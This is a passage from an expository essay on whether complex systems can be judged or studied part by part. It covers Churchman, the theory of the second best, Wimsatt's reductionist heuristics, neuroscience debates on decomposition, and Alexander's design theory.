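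Churchman (1970), in *Singerian Inquiring Systems*, a draft chapter of his 1971 book, gives a good reason to look for disagreement. Suppose a measuring rod and the object it measures are made of the same metal, and the temperature keeps changing. The rod and the object expand and shrink together, so every reading is the same, although neither has a constant length. More readings would not reveal this. The observer has to think of temperature, which appears nowhere in the readings.

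In his 1962 essay, Churchman said that Locke's observer suits people who want to satisfy their curiosity, while Singer's suits an inquiry meant to find new problems. The best way to observe therefore depends on Part 2, the choice of objective. It also depends on Part 11, because Locke's observer can simply pass on a report, whereas Singer's must also pass on the conditions so that others can adjust for them.

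This is a sound argument against treating observation as separable, because the best option changes with the objective. But it doesn't follow that observers need to keep the whole system in view as they work. Someone could set the objective first and then let the observers work on their own, just as a factory can let one department decide before another. To rule that out, Churchman needed a case in which observations keep changing the objective.

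### The elusive experiment

In an ordinary experiment, researchers decide in advance how to classify what they observe and what results would make them reject their hypothesis. Churchman described an "elusive" experiment, which has several phases. After each phase, the researchers can gather more data under the same rules, change the classification or the rejection criterion and then gather more data, or stop and choose the final classification and criterion.

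Letting early findings change what to look for next makes it easy for a determined researcher to find support for a claim. Even if the hypothesis stays fixed, checking the data at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first positive result on a conventional 5% test gives about a 14% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. Yet doctors also let what they learn from examining a patient change what they look for next. Churchman applied this idea to psychoanalysis, whose critics wanted to compare treated patients with untreated ones using a definition of "cure" fixed at the start. But if a cure is different for each patient, and the analyst discovers what it would be only during treatment, nobody can write the definition beforehand.

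Churchman thought that researchers could keep control of an elusive experiment by setting rules in advance for choosing among the three options. They would need objectives clear enough to put a value on each outcome. He added that nobody seemed to have tried to formalise such an experiment. This was slightly unfair to the statistician Abraham Wald, who had worked out rules in the 1940s for when to stop collecting data, although Wald's hypotheses stayed fixed throughout.

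Medicine is a better example than psychoanalysis, because an analyst who revises the idea of a cure during treatment, without a rule for doing so, can call almost any outcome a success. Churchman's remedy also brings back some of the separation he argued against, because once somebody has fixed the rules, the people running the experiment can follow them without consulting anyone else.

### From the 1962 essay to the 1971 book

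*The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971) develops these sketches into a series of inquirers named after Leibniz, Locke, Kant, Hegel and Singer. In the draft of the Singer chapter, Churchman turns Singer's habit into a rule that observers must measure more finely whenever all their readings are identical. When the readings disagree, the observers "sweep in" variables from any science that might explain why.

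For example, an inspector who tests bullets by firing them through one barrel gradually wears it out, so later bullets come out more slowly. If the speed falls by half a metre per second with each shot, a reading of 790 metres per second on the twenty-first shot is equivalent to 800 from a new barrel. Sometimes the missing variable belongs to a different science. The nineteenth-century astronomer Friedrich Bessel explained discrepancies between observers by their reaction times, a subject that belongs to psychology.

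Sweeping in makes "an idea of the whole" more practical than it was in 1962. Observers can start from a particular disagreement and widen the inquiry until they can explain it, without first needing a picture of everything. But Churchman doesn't say when to stop widening it, and by the end of the chapter he has expanded the design of inquiry into the design of the whole social system. He admits that measuring more finely may be extremely difficult, and that a system built on measurement may leave out what is unique about a person.

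The draft also addresses who should compare each part with the whole, which the 1962 conditions left open. Churchman answers that nobody in particular does: "the system is controlled, but no component is the controller". This avoids putting one manager who sees everything in charge, but it doesn't explain how the people in the system would reach a decision.

### The theory of the second best

Churchman argued mostly from examples. Six years earlier, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, two economists at the London School of Economics, had published a mathematical result that supports part of his case. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) showed that if one condition for an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

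A small example shows why. Suppose that a system has two parts with settings x and y, and that its value is

W = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² − c(x − y)².

The first two terms penalise each part for missing its own ideal setting of 1. The third penalises a mismatch between the parts, and c is the strength of the coupling. The best possible result is W = 0, when x and y are both 1. Now suppose that x is stuck at 0. Then

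W = −1 − (y − 1)² − cy².

The slope of W with respect to y is −2(y − 1) − 2cy, which is zero when

y = 1/(1 + c).

If c is 0, the best y is still 1, so whoever controls y can ignore the trouble with x. If c is 1, the best y is 0.5, which gives W = −1.5, compared with −2 if y stays at 1. Simon had in mind systems like the one where c is 0.01. The best y is then 0.99, and leaving it at 1 lowers W by only about 0.0001.

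Lipsey and Lancaster's own theorem concerns trade-offs among at least three quantities that share a constraint. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (Daoust 2024) gives an example with a apples, b bananas and c cherries. Welfare is ab + bc + ca, and a formula limits the combinations that a person can have. The highest possible welfare is about 1.218, with equal amounts of bananas and cherries. Suppose the trade-off between apples and cherries is then distorted, for example by a 100% tax on apples. Following the ideal rule for bananas and cherries, which still means equal amounts, now gives a welfare of about 1.097, while taking 1.5 times as many cherries as bananas gives 1.108. The difference is small, but the ideal rule is now the wrong one, even though nobody has interfered with bananas or cherries.

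The direction of the correction can also be hard to guess. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls the case of a country that makes one good and imports two others, one of which carries a tariff that cannot be removed. If people tend to use the second import together with the domestic good, it should carry a higher tariff than the first. If it is a substitute for both of the other goods, its tariff should be lower than the fixed one but above zero. If people use the two imports together, the government should subsidise the second.

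According to Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, Lancaster wrote the proof so quickly that mistakes got into print, and he and Lipsey both later reprinted a corrected version. The result applies well beyond tariffs. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that it is about optimisation in general, and extends it to political ideals such as freedom and equality.

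The theorem of second best has limits. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz explains that the ideal rules for the remaining quantities still hold only if both the measure of value and the constraint are separable. Schwarz also notes that the theorem is about the ratios at which quantities trade off, so the best amount of any one of them may stay the same. And if the things that are valuable in themselves add up, the right aim is still to get as much of them as possible.

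### Whether to fix one thing at a time

Much economic advice identifies a distortion, such as a tax or a monopoly, and recommends removing it. The theory of the second best implies that this can make things worse while other distortions remain. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston replied in 1965 that the theory does not apply where the economy is separable, because the ideal rules then still hold in one part whatever is wrong in another. They also thought it unhelpful, and probably not feasible, to treat every economic problem as a problem about the whole economy.

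Lipsey accepted the logic but knew of few, if any, demonstrated cases of separability. Davis and Whinston had also used separability in a study of firms that impose costs on each other. They argued that taxes and bargaining were likely to solve the problem only if one firm's activity did not affect the other's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Montgomery (1976), in *Separability and vanishing externalities*, thought even this too optimistic, because the assumptions that make the solution work rule out any observable effect between the firms.

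A more useful result holds when people's ranking of the goods in a group doesn't depend on what else they choose. Economists call this weak separability, although it is closer to Churchman's strong kind. According to *Incentive separability* (2023), Gauthier and Laroque showed in 2009 that a standard theorem about efficient markets applies to such a group on its own, whatever the distortions elsewhere.

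The economist Arnold Harberger made an argument similar to Simon's. He thought that a policy change matters only in markets that are already distorted and that the change affects, and that few markets meet both conditions. Lipsey replied that close to 100% of economic activity is distorted in some way, and that only evidence from each case could show how far a change spreads. His figure was also a judgement, but he is right that nobody can settle that question in general.

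*Towards a Theory of Third-Best*, first published by Yew-Kwang Ng in 1977, defends the ideal rules on the grounds that officials often know too little to improve on them. Ng calls this ignorance "informational poverty". In the earlier example with c = 1, the best y is 0.5 if x is 0 and 1.5 if x is 2. An official who moves y from 1 to 0.5 raises W from −2 to −1.5 if x is 0, but lowers it from −2 to −3.5 if x is 2. If the two values of x are equally likely, the official therefore does best on average by leaving y at its ideal setting of 1. Ng's argument also requires the damage to grow faster and faster as a setting moves away from its best value.

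Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, objects that no real official starts from the ideal. If y is already at some other value, and the official has no idea which direction would be an improvement, Ng's argument favours leaving it where it is. Lipsey adds that the damage can't keep growing faster forever, since no tax on peanuts, however high, would reduce a country's welfare to zero. This second objection matters less, because the damage begins to level off only at high taxes. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey calculated that point for a simple economy with three goods, and in every case he tried it took a tax of at least 68%.

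The same calculations show that the ideal rule can do harm. If the three goods are equally important and one of them carries a permanent 100% tax, abolishing any tax of up to 61% on another makes people worse off. This isn't a fair test of Ng's argument, because an official who knew about the 100% tax, and knew that the goods were substitutes, would know that the other good should carry some tax as well.

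Lipsey and Ng are describing two kinds of ignorance. Ng's official doesn't know whether the rest of the economy has moved the best setting above or below the ideal one, while Lipsey's doesn't know whether the best setting is above or below the present one. If y is at 3 and x is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the official should move y back to 1, because that raises the average W from −10 to −2. If the official has no idea whether to raise or lower y from 3, Lipsey's advice is better. In their joint *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agreed that both theories are formally correct but still disagreed about whether Ng's applies where the ideal rule is not already in force.

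Lipsey thought economists could not work out the best policy for the whole economy. He recommended piecemeal changes with narrower aims instead, such as cutting pollution by a given amount as cheaply as possible, and said advisers should use local knowledge and watch for side effects. The theory of the second best therefore supports Churchman's claim that a sensible rule for one part can be wrong because of the others, but Lipsey, its co-author, did not think anyone could get the view of the whole that Churchman wanted.

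### A whole that nobody can observe

The main objection to Churchman's principle is that if the condition of a part depends on the state of the whole system, somebody has to know that state to judge the part, and nobody does. Churchman admitted as much at the end of his 1962 essay, where he called the existence of a perfect overall system the most complicated hypothesis possible and said nobody would ever prove it.

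Churchman kept the hypothesis because he thought nobody could set standards without it. A missile's designer may consider it perfect if it always destroys its target. Someone planning a country's defence may want a missile that prevents destruction, and would then judge the same design differently. A still wider view might change the standard again. Churchman found this argument in Leibniz, who held that only the most general system supplies the right standard for any part. Leibniz identified the perfect system with God and tried to prove that God exists, but Kant later exposed the flaws in such proofs. Churchman instead treated the whole as something inquirers have to assume, much as people who measure a table assume it has a true length, although no measurement gives that length exactly.

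A purchasing department can't work out from that how much to order. But Churchman's basic principle requires only that designers estimate what the whole should be like, and the earlier example shows when an estimate helps. Let c be 1 and x be 0 again. If an official guesses that x is g and chooses the best y for that guess, y is (1 + g)/2, and W falls short of its best achievable value by g²/2. Someone who ignores the rest of the system and sets y at 1 is in effect guessing that x is 1, which gives a shortfall of 0.5. A guess of 0.4 reduces the shortfall to 0.08, but a guess of −2 increases it to 2.

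Churchman was right that people who judge a part by itself are assuming that the rest of the whole is as it should be. But an estimate of the whole is an improvement only if it is closer to the truth than that assumption, and a bad estimate can be much worse. Learning a little more about the whole may not help either. *The Epistemology of Second Best* argues that more knowledge does not necessarily lead to better decisions, even when it is free. For example, an analyst who has overlooked two influences that cancel each other out will get a worse answer after correcting for only one.

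### Small steps, good-enough targets and boundaries

Other writers agreed that nobody can know the whole but drew different conclusions. Suppose a hospital wants to send patients home sooner after operations.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, would have advised the hospital to take a small step, such as shortening stays by one day, and see what happened. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that administrators should compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, and expect to correct their mistakes as they go. Lindblom knew that this method, now called incrementalism, overlooks important consequences, but he expected that other agencies or interest groups would usually speak up for whatever the first agency had neglected.

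Incrementalism works badly when two changes are useful only together, as in the factory that stayed at 7 when it could have scored 8.

Simon's answer was satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that achieves it. The hospital might aim for an average stay of four days, with no more than 5% of patients returning within a month, and stop looking once it found a policy that met both targets. Simon expected people to raise their targets when good options were easy to find and lower them when such options were hard to find.

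Satisficing is far less demanding than Churchman's principle, and people can actually do it. Churchman still considered it a case of the separability principle, because a satisficer takes satisfaction as a sign that the situation is under control. That sign can be misleading. If the purchasing department has a target of $2,500 a year and still assumes that storage costs $4 a unit, it will report a cost of $2,000 and be satisfied, when the true cost is already $5,000.

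Both methods could also overlook the relatives who have to change dressings and take unpaid leave when patients come home early. Werner Ulrich, who studied with Churchman at Berkeley, examined such omissions in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). He argued that every proposal depends on boundary judgements, decisions about which facts and whose interests count. Since nobody can see the whole, no expert can prove that a boundary is in the right place. A relative with no medical training is therefore as entitled to challenge it as a surgeon.

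Ulrich's method, boundary critique, consists of twelve questions about who benefits from a plan, who controls the resources, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for people who are affected but have no say. Each has two versions, one about how things are and one about how they ought to be. Ulrich built on Churchman's list of roles. In the 1970 draft, Churchman distinguishes the client, whom a system serves, from its decision maker and its designer, and suggests measuring progress by how far all three are the same people. Ulrich added the witness, who speaks for those affected.

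Boundary critique is more practical than asking what the whole system needs, because the hospital can find out who decided to leave the relatives' time out of its costs. But it helps more with identifying who has been left out than with deciding what to do about it. The hospital might agree that a relative's lost wages should count and still not know how much in lost wages would justify keeping the patient another day. The questions also help only if somebody notices that the relatives are affected and the hospital has to listen to them. Lindblom's method has the same weakness, since relatives who look after patients at home may have no organisation to represent them.

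## The view that separation is a fallible method with predictable errors

Biologists have to study the liver before they understand the whole organism, even though they can't assume that it is only weakly linked to the rest of the body. Several philosophers of biology therefore treat separation as a method that often goes wrong, but in ways researchers can learn to expect.

### Aggregate, composed and evolved systems

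The philosopher William Wimsatt's *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) builds on the ecologist Richard Levins's 1970 classification of systems. Levins called a system aggregate if the properties of the whole are statistics of the properties of its parts. For example, the people in a crowd may push one another and talk, but this doesn't change their average height.

A composed system is like an engineer's circuit. The connections between the parts now matter, but an engineer can still specify each part completely by studying it alone. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a loop with a voltage source make an oscillator, although none of them oscillates by itself. Bench measurements of each component, together with the wiring diagram, are enough to calculate the frequency. (As with the pump on its test bench, this doesn't show which capacitor would be best.)

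In an evolved system, the parts "have evolved together and are not even obviously separable". Studying parts separately works for aggregate and composed systems because people can identify the parts, and because each part responds the same way in isolation as in the system. Neither condition is guaranteed in an evolved system. Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, gives the example of memory, which might belong to molecules, to circuits of neurons, to whole brains, or to people who have grown up in a society.

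### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

Wimsatt sets four conditions that a property of the whole must meet before anyone can call it a mere sum of its parts.

| Condition | Test | Mass of a bag of coins |
|---|---|---|
| Intersubstitution | Does the property stay the same if someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones? | Shuffling the coins changes nothing. |
| Size scaling | Does adding or removing parts change only the amount of the property? | Another coin just makes the bag heavier. |
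| Decomposition and reaggregation | Does the property stay the same if someone splits the whole into groups and recombines them? | Weighing the coins in two batches gives the same total. |
| Linearity | Are the parts free of any tendency to help or hinder one another in producing the property? | No coin makes another coin heavier. |

Mass passes however anyone divides the bag. Wimsatt thinks that little else does, apart from the other quantities that physics conserves, such as momentum and electric charge. Volume fails, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. (Wimsatt goes too far in saying that it takes up less room than the water alone, which isn't true of table salt.)

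Ideal amplifiers connected in a row pass all four tests, which shows how easily a property can seem to pass. If one amplifier doubles a signal and the next triples it, the signal comes out six times as strong, and reversing their order makes no difference. Adding a third amplifier just multiplies the signal again, and treating two of them as one unit doesn't change the result. Wimsatt counts the linearity condition as met because loudness in decibels follows the logarithm of the signal, and logarithms add.

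Real amplifiers have a maximum output voltage. Suppose it is 5 volts for the doubling amplifier and 30 for the tripling one. A 2-volt signal that goes through the doubling amplifier first comes out of the pair at 12 volts. If it goes through the tripling amplifier first, it reaches the doubling amplifier at 6 volts and comes out at 5. Even ideal amplifiers fail the tests if an engineer connects some of them side by side instead of in a row.

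An equation can hide this kind of failure. Levins had two formulas for the fitness W of an organism that spends a proportion pᵢ of its time in environment i, where its fitness is Wᵢ:

W = Σ pᵢWᵢ for an environment made of small patches, and

W = Π Wᵢ^pᵢ for one made of large patches.

If an organism divides its time equally between two environments in which its fitness is 0.9 and 0.1, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.3. Rearranging many small patches into a few large ones turns the first case into the second, although fitness seems to pass the rearrangement test in each case because neither formula includes the order of the patches. Wimsatt imagines a checkerboard with squares ten metres across, where the air is at 50°C over the black squares and 0°C over the white ones. A water buffalo could cross it comfortably because its bulk evens out the temperature. A fruit fly would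 die or suffer badly before it reached the other side.

Scientists still have a good reason to make such assumptions, because they can greatly reduce the number of equations to solve. The geneticist Richard Lewontin worked out how many equations it takes to predict the evolution of one gene when ten genes, each with two variants, affect the result. With no simplifying assumptions, it takes 524,799. Assuming that eggs and sperm unite at random reduces this to 1,023. Assuming as well that the variants of different genes occur independently reduces it to 10, and assuming that the effects of the genes simply add up reduces it to 1. Wimsatt worries that people then forget the three assumptions.

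### Why the environment gets simplified first

Taking an organism apart is a typical method of reductionist research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) defines methodological reduction as the idea that biologists learn most by studying living things at the lowest possible level. It adds that this idea doesn't follow from the fact that organisms consist of molecules.

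Wimsatt treats the techniques of such research as heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort but don't guarantee a correct answer. Their errors are systematic, so someone who understands how a heuristic works can predict where it will fail, and sometimes in which direction.

His main prediction follows from a short argument. Choosing a system to study divides the world into that system and its environment. The world is too complicated to study in full, so the researcher has to simplify something. Reductionists want to explain the system by its internal parts, so they simplify the environment first and most severely. Many begin by assuming that the environment is uniform and constant. If they assumed the same about the system, they would have no parts left to study.

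Wimsatt lists twenty heuristics and biases, and the table gives half of them. The examples of fitness, Mendel, the spark plug and haemoglobin are his.

| Bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Simplifying the environment before the system | An ecologist models every age group in a population of deer but keeps the weather constant. |
| Looking for causes only inside the system | A doctor examines a patient's lungs and never asks about her damp flat. |
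| Blaming a model's failure on its account of the inside | When the deer forecast fails, the ecologist adds more age groups. |
| Treating a relation as a property of one thing | Biologists describe fitness as a property of a gene, though it also depends on the environment. |
| Holding the environment constant, then concluding that it doesn't matter | A plant breeder compares varieties in a single greenhouse. |
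| Choosing unusually regular cases | Mendel used 7 of 22 characters, which the environment hardly affected. |
| Combining results from different conditions | A biochemist describes a cell using enzymes that laboratories tested at different temperatures. |
| Taking a part's function to be whatever goes wrong without it | An engine sputters without a spark plug, so the plug must be a "sputter suppressor". |
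| Stopping the search after finding one function | Researchers who knew that haemoglobin carried oxygen overlooked its part in carrying nitric oxide. |
| Choosing problems to suit a favourite tool | A laboratory asks only the questions that fruit flies can answer. |

A heuristic can also replace the original question with an easier one. The study of heredity once had to explain both how organisms develop their traits and how they pass them on. In 1909 the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan complained that Mendel's theory did not address development. Within a few years his own group was explaining inheritance so well by the behaviour of chromosomes that it left development out. In 1922 his former student Hermann Muller justified this by arguing that mutations that disrupted very different functions were all equally heritable, so the causes of transmission had to be distinct from the causes of development.

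Separation succeeded here, because geneticists could study transmission alone. But it would be a mistake to say that they had solved the original problem of heredity. According to Wimsatt, biologists reunited the two halves of that problem only in the last decades of the twentieth century.

### How models of group selection left out the groups

Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because groups that have it do better than other groups, even if it harms the individuals who have it. In most mathematical models from the 1960s and 1970s, group selection had little effect. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed the models' assumptions in 1978, and Wimsatt argued in 1980 that this result was due to those assumptions.

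In an invented example, two groups have 100 members each, some of whom cooperate. Everyone in a group benefits from its cooperators, but cooperating reduces each cooperator's number of offspring by 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4.5 | 1.5 | |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
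| Cooperators among the offspring | 360 of 460 (78%) | 30 of 190 (16%) | 390 of 650 (60%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group, but it rises from 50% to 60% overall because group A leaves far more offspring than group B.

The next step depends on how the offspring form new groups. In many of the models, they all enter one "migrant pool" and are sorted into new groups at random. If the groups are large, each has about 60% cooperators, so no group has an advantage over any other. Non-cooperators still do better inside each group, so the overall share of cooperators falls to 57% by the next generation and keeps falling.

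Suppose instead that the founders of each new group all come from the same old group, and that each old group founds new groups in proportion to its offspring, so A founds more than B. The share of cooperators rises to 68% in the next generation. Their share still falls inside every group, so the overall rise can't continue indefinitely unless something keeps making the groups different. Chance can do this if each new group has only a few founders.

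For someone modelling genes or individuals, the other groups are part of the environment, and a well-mixed pool is about the simplest environment there is. Wimsatt says one assumption in these models was equivalent to assuming that groups did not exist, and he was not surprised that group selection then had no significant effect. "Did not exist" slightly exaggerates the case of the migrant pool, because small groups drawn from the same pool still differ by chance. But his main criticism is right, because a model that removes most of the differences between groups can't be good evidence that those differences have little effect.

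This doesn't show that group selection is important in nature. Its importance depends on how real groups form and how much they differ, which a modeller can't find out by improving the description of the individuals.

### Redrawing boundaries and comparing methods

Wimsatt's remedy is to keep using reductionist methods but to study the same thing with the system's boundary drawn in several places. Researchers simplify whatever lies outside the system, so moving the boundary changes what they simplify. If a result changes too, it may be a product of the simplification. For example, a biologist who treats the whole collection of groups as the system has to say how new groups form. Wimsatt also suggests modelling a process one level above and one level below the level of interest to see whether the assumptions still make sense there.

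The best way to divide a system also depends on the question. To predict which combinations of genes will appear in eggs and sperm, dividing the genome into chromosomes works better than dividing it into single genes, because genes close together on a chromosome tend to stay together. Even chromosomes are not independent units, because each parent contributes a set of them, and it takes several generations of random mating to break up the combinations. Wimsatt concludes that biologists need genes, chromosomes, eggs and sperm, and whole genotypes as units for different problems. When a division works very well for one problem, biologists can be tempted to treat its units as all that matters.

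His other remedy is to put more trust in whatever several independent methods can detect, a property he calls robustness. For example, geneticists worked out the order of genes on chromosomes by counting how often pairs of traits were inherited together. They also used microscopes to find missing pieces of chromosome and checked which traits were affected. A mistake in counting offspring would be unlikely to produce a matching mistake at the microscope, so agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the order is right.

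Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if they share a source of error. Churchman's metal rod gave identical readings of a metal object because the temperature changed both. Models of group selection could likewise agree because they all used a migrant pool. Adding another such model would have made the conclusion look stronger without making it more likely to be true. The methods themselves may not reveal a shared error, so someone has to check what they have in common.

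### Learning from a failed division

Wimsatt mostly explains how to catch mistakes, but William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe how researchers make progress by making mistakes. Their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* covers two heuristics: decomposition, which means working out which tasks a system has to perform, and localization, which means finding the components that perform them.

*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) illustrates the usual course of such research with language. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area at the front of the brain. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke argued that different areas perform the several tasks involved in language. In this kind of model, each area passes its results to the next. Later researchers often find that information also flows backwards, so the components regulate one another.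 Bechtel and Richardson call such a system integrated.

Broca's proposal was too simple, but Bechtel thinks simplicity helps at the start, because new evidence can clearly show what is wrong with a simple account and how to revise it. A vague claim that the whole brain produces speech would have been harder to refute and would have given Wernicke less to work with.

Genetics provides an even better example. Around 1902, Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed that Mendel's hereditary factors were located on chromosomes. The philosopher Lindley Darden later listed ten ways factors and chromosomes correspond, but according to Wimsatt, biologists could have known of only three when Boveri and Sutton wrote. The others were predictions. For example, there are far more characters than chromosomes, so many factors must share a chromosome and should be inherited together. This contradicted Mendel's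 rule that factors sort independently, and the exceptions helped geneticists map the genes.

Researchers learn most from a failure when it appears in data they already collect. Geneticists were already counting offspring, so they noticed when traits were inherited together. But if researchers keep the environment constant and don't record it, as Wimsatt expects them to, they may never see the failure that Bechtel and Richardson want them to learn from.

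### Whether brains can be divided into parts with jobs

Some philosophers think studying parts separately fails when the parts constantly affect one another. Timothy van Gelder used James Watt's governor for steam engines to argue for a different way of explaining the mind. When the engine runs too fast, two arms on a spindle swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder contrasted the governor with a computer program that would regulate the engine in separate steps.

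Bechtel replied that the governor does have parts with different jobs, though not the jobs a programmer would have listed in advance. The arms respond to speed, the linkage transmits their movement and the valve controls the steam. Bechtel also denied that heavy interaction rules out a division of labour. One map of the macaque monkey's visual system has 32 areas and about 300 sets of connections, roughly a third of all those possible, but some areas mainly process colour and others shape or movement.

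In 2013, Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero made the stronger claim that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both decomposition and localization, because they rely on the properties of a whole network and how it changes over time. Charles Rathkopf argued similarly that patterns across a network can matter more than anything about its individual members. For example, how fast a disease spreads depends partly on how many steps separate people in a network of contacts, which is not a property of any one person.

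Daniel Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that these arguments refute only one kind of decomposition, which he calls atomism. Atomism holds that researchers can describe each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and should explain the whole from those functions. Burnston agrees that this is false of complex systems. His alternative, contextualism, allows a part's function to change with context. On this view, a brain is decomposable if researchers can say what each area does in a given context, and if different areas change their functions in different ways.

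One of his examples is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as processing motion. Cells in MT also respond to depth, even when nothing is moving. About 94% of them respond to both, so dividing MT into a motion area and a depth area would not fix the old description.

An experiment on monkeys shows how the same cells might serve different functions in different tasks. Ryan Canolty and colleagues recorded from cells in the motor cortex while the monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor using only their brain activity. The cells' firing was related to a background electrical rhythm in both tasks, but the relation differed between the tasks, and each pattern returned when the monkeys repeated the task.

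Burnston also answers Rathkopf with a study of human memory. Volunteers drove around a virtual town and later recalled either which shops were close together or the order in which they had visited them. Activity in several brain regions synchronised at 1 to 4 cycles a second for questions about place and at 7 to 10 for questions about order. The medial temporal lobe was the best-connected region in both cases. The researchers used the kind of network measurements Rathkopf had in mind, but took the results as evidence that this region had its own function, coordinating the others.

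This is a good reply to anyone who infers from interaction alone that a brain has no division of labour. It is weaker as evidence that the proposed jobs are the right ones, because most of Burnston's studies are correlational, as he acknowledges. Some evidence does come from interventions, such as the finding that interrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex in rats impaired the encoding of memories.

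Contextualism also removes much of the appeal of separation. Someone who records from MT has to know what the animal is looking at, and perhaps what other areas are doing, before saying what MT contributes. On Burnston's view, parts have functions, but researchers can't discover all of them by studying one part under one set of conditions. This is compatible with Churchman's view that the rest of the system matters when judging a part.

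### Which of these claims conflict

Burnston and his opponents agree that brain areas don't have fixed functions independent of context, and that neuroscientists should study networks and changes over time. They disagree about how to explain cognitive abilities such as memory. Silberstein and Chemero think that interactions between the parts leave no useful way to divide the explanation among them, whereas Burnston thinks researchers can divide it differently in each context. One successful decomposition is enough to refute the claim that interaction always prevents decomposition, but it doesn't show that every cognitive ability can be decomposed, and Burnston doesn't say that it does.

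The philosopher Collin Rice argues that idealised models don't divide into true parts that provide the explanation and false parts that are harmless. His claim is easy to confuse with Silberstein and Chemero's, but it is about models rather than the things they represent. A brain could have parts with distinct jobs even if the best model of it were false throughout, and a system with no separable parts could be represented by a model whose assumptions are separate.

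Rice's claim poses some difficulty for Wimsatt, who traces a wrong answer to particular false assumptions. If a model's assumptions work only in combination, nobody can remove one and see what difference it made. In the example of the two groups, however, changing only how new groups form reversed the result. Whether assumptions can be tested separately may therefore have to be determined for each model.

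A thesis at the London School of Economics defends decomposition for biochemical pathways, in which a series of enzymes turns one substance into another, but rejects Simon's near-decomposability as the right account of modularity there. It agrees with Bechtel about taking such systems apart and disagrees with Simon only about what makes this possible. The two positions are compatible. When a cell breaks down sugar, most of the enzymes work on what the previous one produced, so the steps are strongly linked, but a biochemist can still say which reaction each enzyme speeds up.

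## The view that separable parts have to be built

Biologists have to study whatever parts evolution has produced, but engineers designing a new machine can choose its parts. Many designers therefore care more about whether they can make a system separable than about whether it already is.

### Grouping requirements that affect one another

The architect Christopher Alexander proposed a method for this in his 1964 book *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*. He thought people found it almost impossible to describe a good fit between a design and its use, but easily noticed particular failures, which he called misfits. Steadman's *Christopher Alexander and 'Notes on the Synthesis of Form'* includes some of his misfits for a kettle, which include being hard to pick up when hot and failing to pour cleanly. The designer lists the possible misfits and records which pairs interact, meaning that fixing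 one might affect the other. A computer then divides the list into groups with many interactions inside them and few between them, so the designer can work on each group more or less separately.

Gabriel (2023), in *Notes on "Notes on the Synthesis of Form"*, describes the model behind this method. The model is a set of lights, each of which stands for a misfit when it is on. Every second, a light that is on has a 50% chance of going off, because designers are trying to correct the misfit. A light that is off has a 50% chance of coming on if it is linked to one that is on, because correcting one misfit can cause another. Once all the lights are off, they stay off, and the design is finished.

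Suppose ten lights are all on at the start. With no links between them, they take about 5 seconds on average to all go off. If every light is linked to every other, each has a 50% chance of being on in the next second while any light is on. The chance that all ten are off in the next second is then 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the average wait is about 17 minutes. If the lights instead form two groups of five, with each light linked to every other light in its group and to none in the other group, the average wait is 48 seconds.

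Alexander's main example was the redesign of an Indian village of about 600 people. He listed 141 requirements with about 1,400 interactions, and presented a division into four large groups and twelve smaller ones. Gabriel could not reproduce this division with modern methods or with his own versions of Alexander's programs. He also ran one program, which starts from random divisions, 100 times on one of the four large groups. It gave 70 different results, all with equally good scores for the first split, so the interactions did not determine a single natural way to divide the problem. Alexander himself had noticed another difficulty, that the most natural groups often overlap.

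Steadman objects that nobody can list detailed misfits before choosing a form. A spring-driven clock needs an escapement, the mechanism that releases the spring's energy in regular steps, but an electric clock does not. Designers can't consider how an escapement might fail until they decide to use a spring. According to *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Alexander conceded that no formal procedure could select the misfits. His method can therefore separate only problems that somebody has already thought of.

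### Why a city is not a tree

In *A City is Not a Tree*, published a year after his book, Alexander attacked the kind of plan his own method had produced. Such plans are trees, in which two units can share parts only if one contains the other. Alexander described a street corner in Berkeley where people waiting at a red light read the newspapers in a rack at the entrance to a drugstore, and sometimes buy one. The rack forms one unit with the drugstore and another with the traffic light and the pavement. No tree can include both units, because they share the rack but neither contains the other.

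A plan for the English town of Middlesbrough had the same problem on a larger scale. The planner Ruth Glass recommended dividing the town into 29 neighbourhoods. But she found that schools, clubs, post offices and grocers drew their users from areas that matched neither the neighbourhoods nor one another. Alexander thought designers kept drawing trees because nobody can picture several overlapping groups at once.

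Alexander preferred a semilattice, in which the part that two overlapping units share is also a unit. Harary and Rockey (1976) replied in *A city is not a semilattice either* that this structure was still too simple and that even an ordinary grid of streets did not fit it, but they were using a different definition, based on paths between points. Under Alexander's own definition, anyone can turn any collection of units into a semilattice by adding all the overlaps to the list, so telling planners to build one hardly limits what they can build. Alexander admitted that he couldn't yet show them a plan, and that the wrong kind of overlap produces chaos.

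His criticism of trees is more convincing than his alternative, because removing an overlap can destroy something people use. But a planner has little control over where people shop or make friends, whereas a programmer can decide what the parts of a program share.

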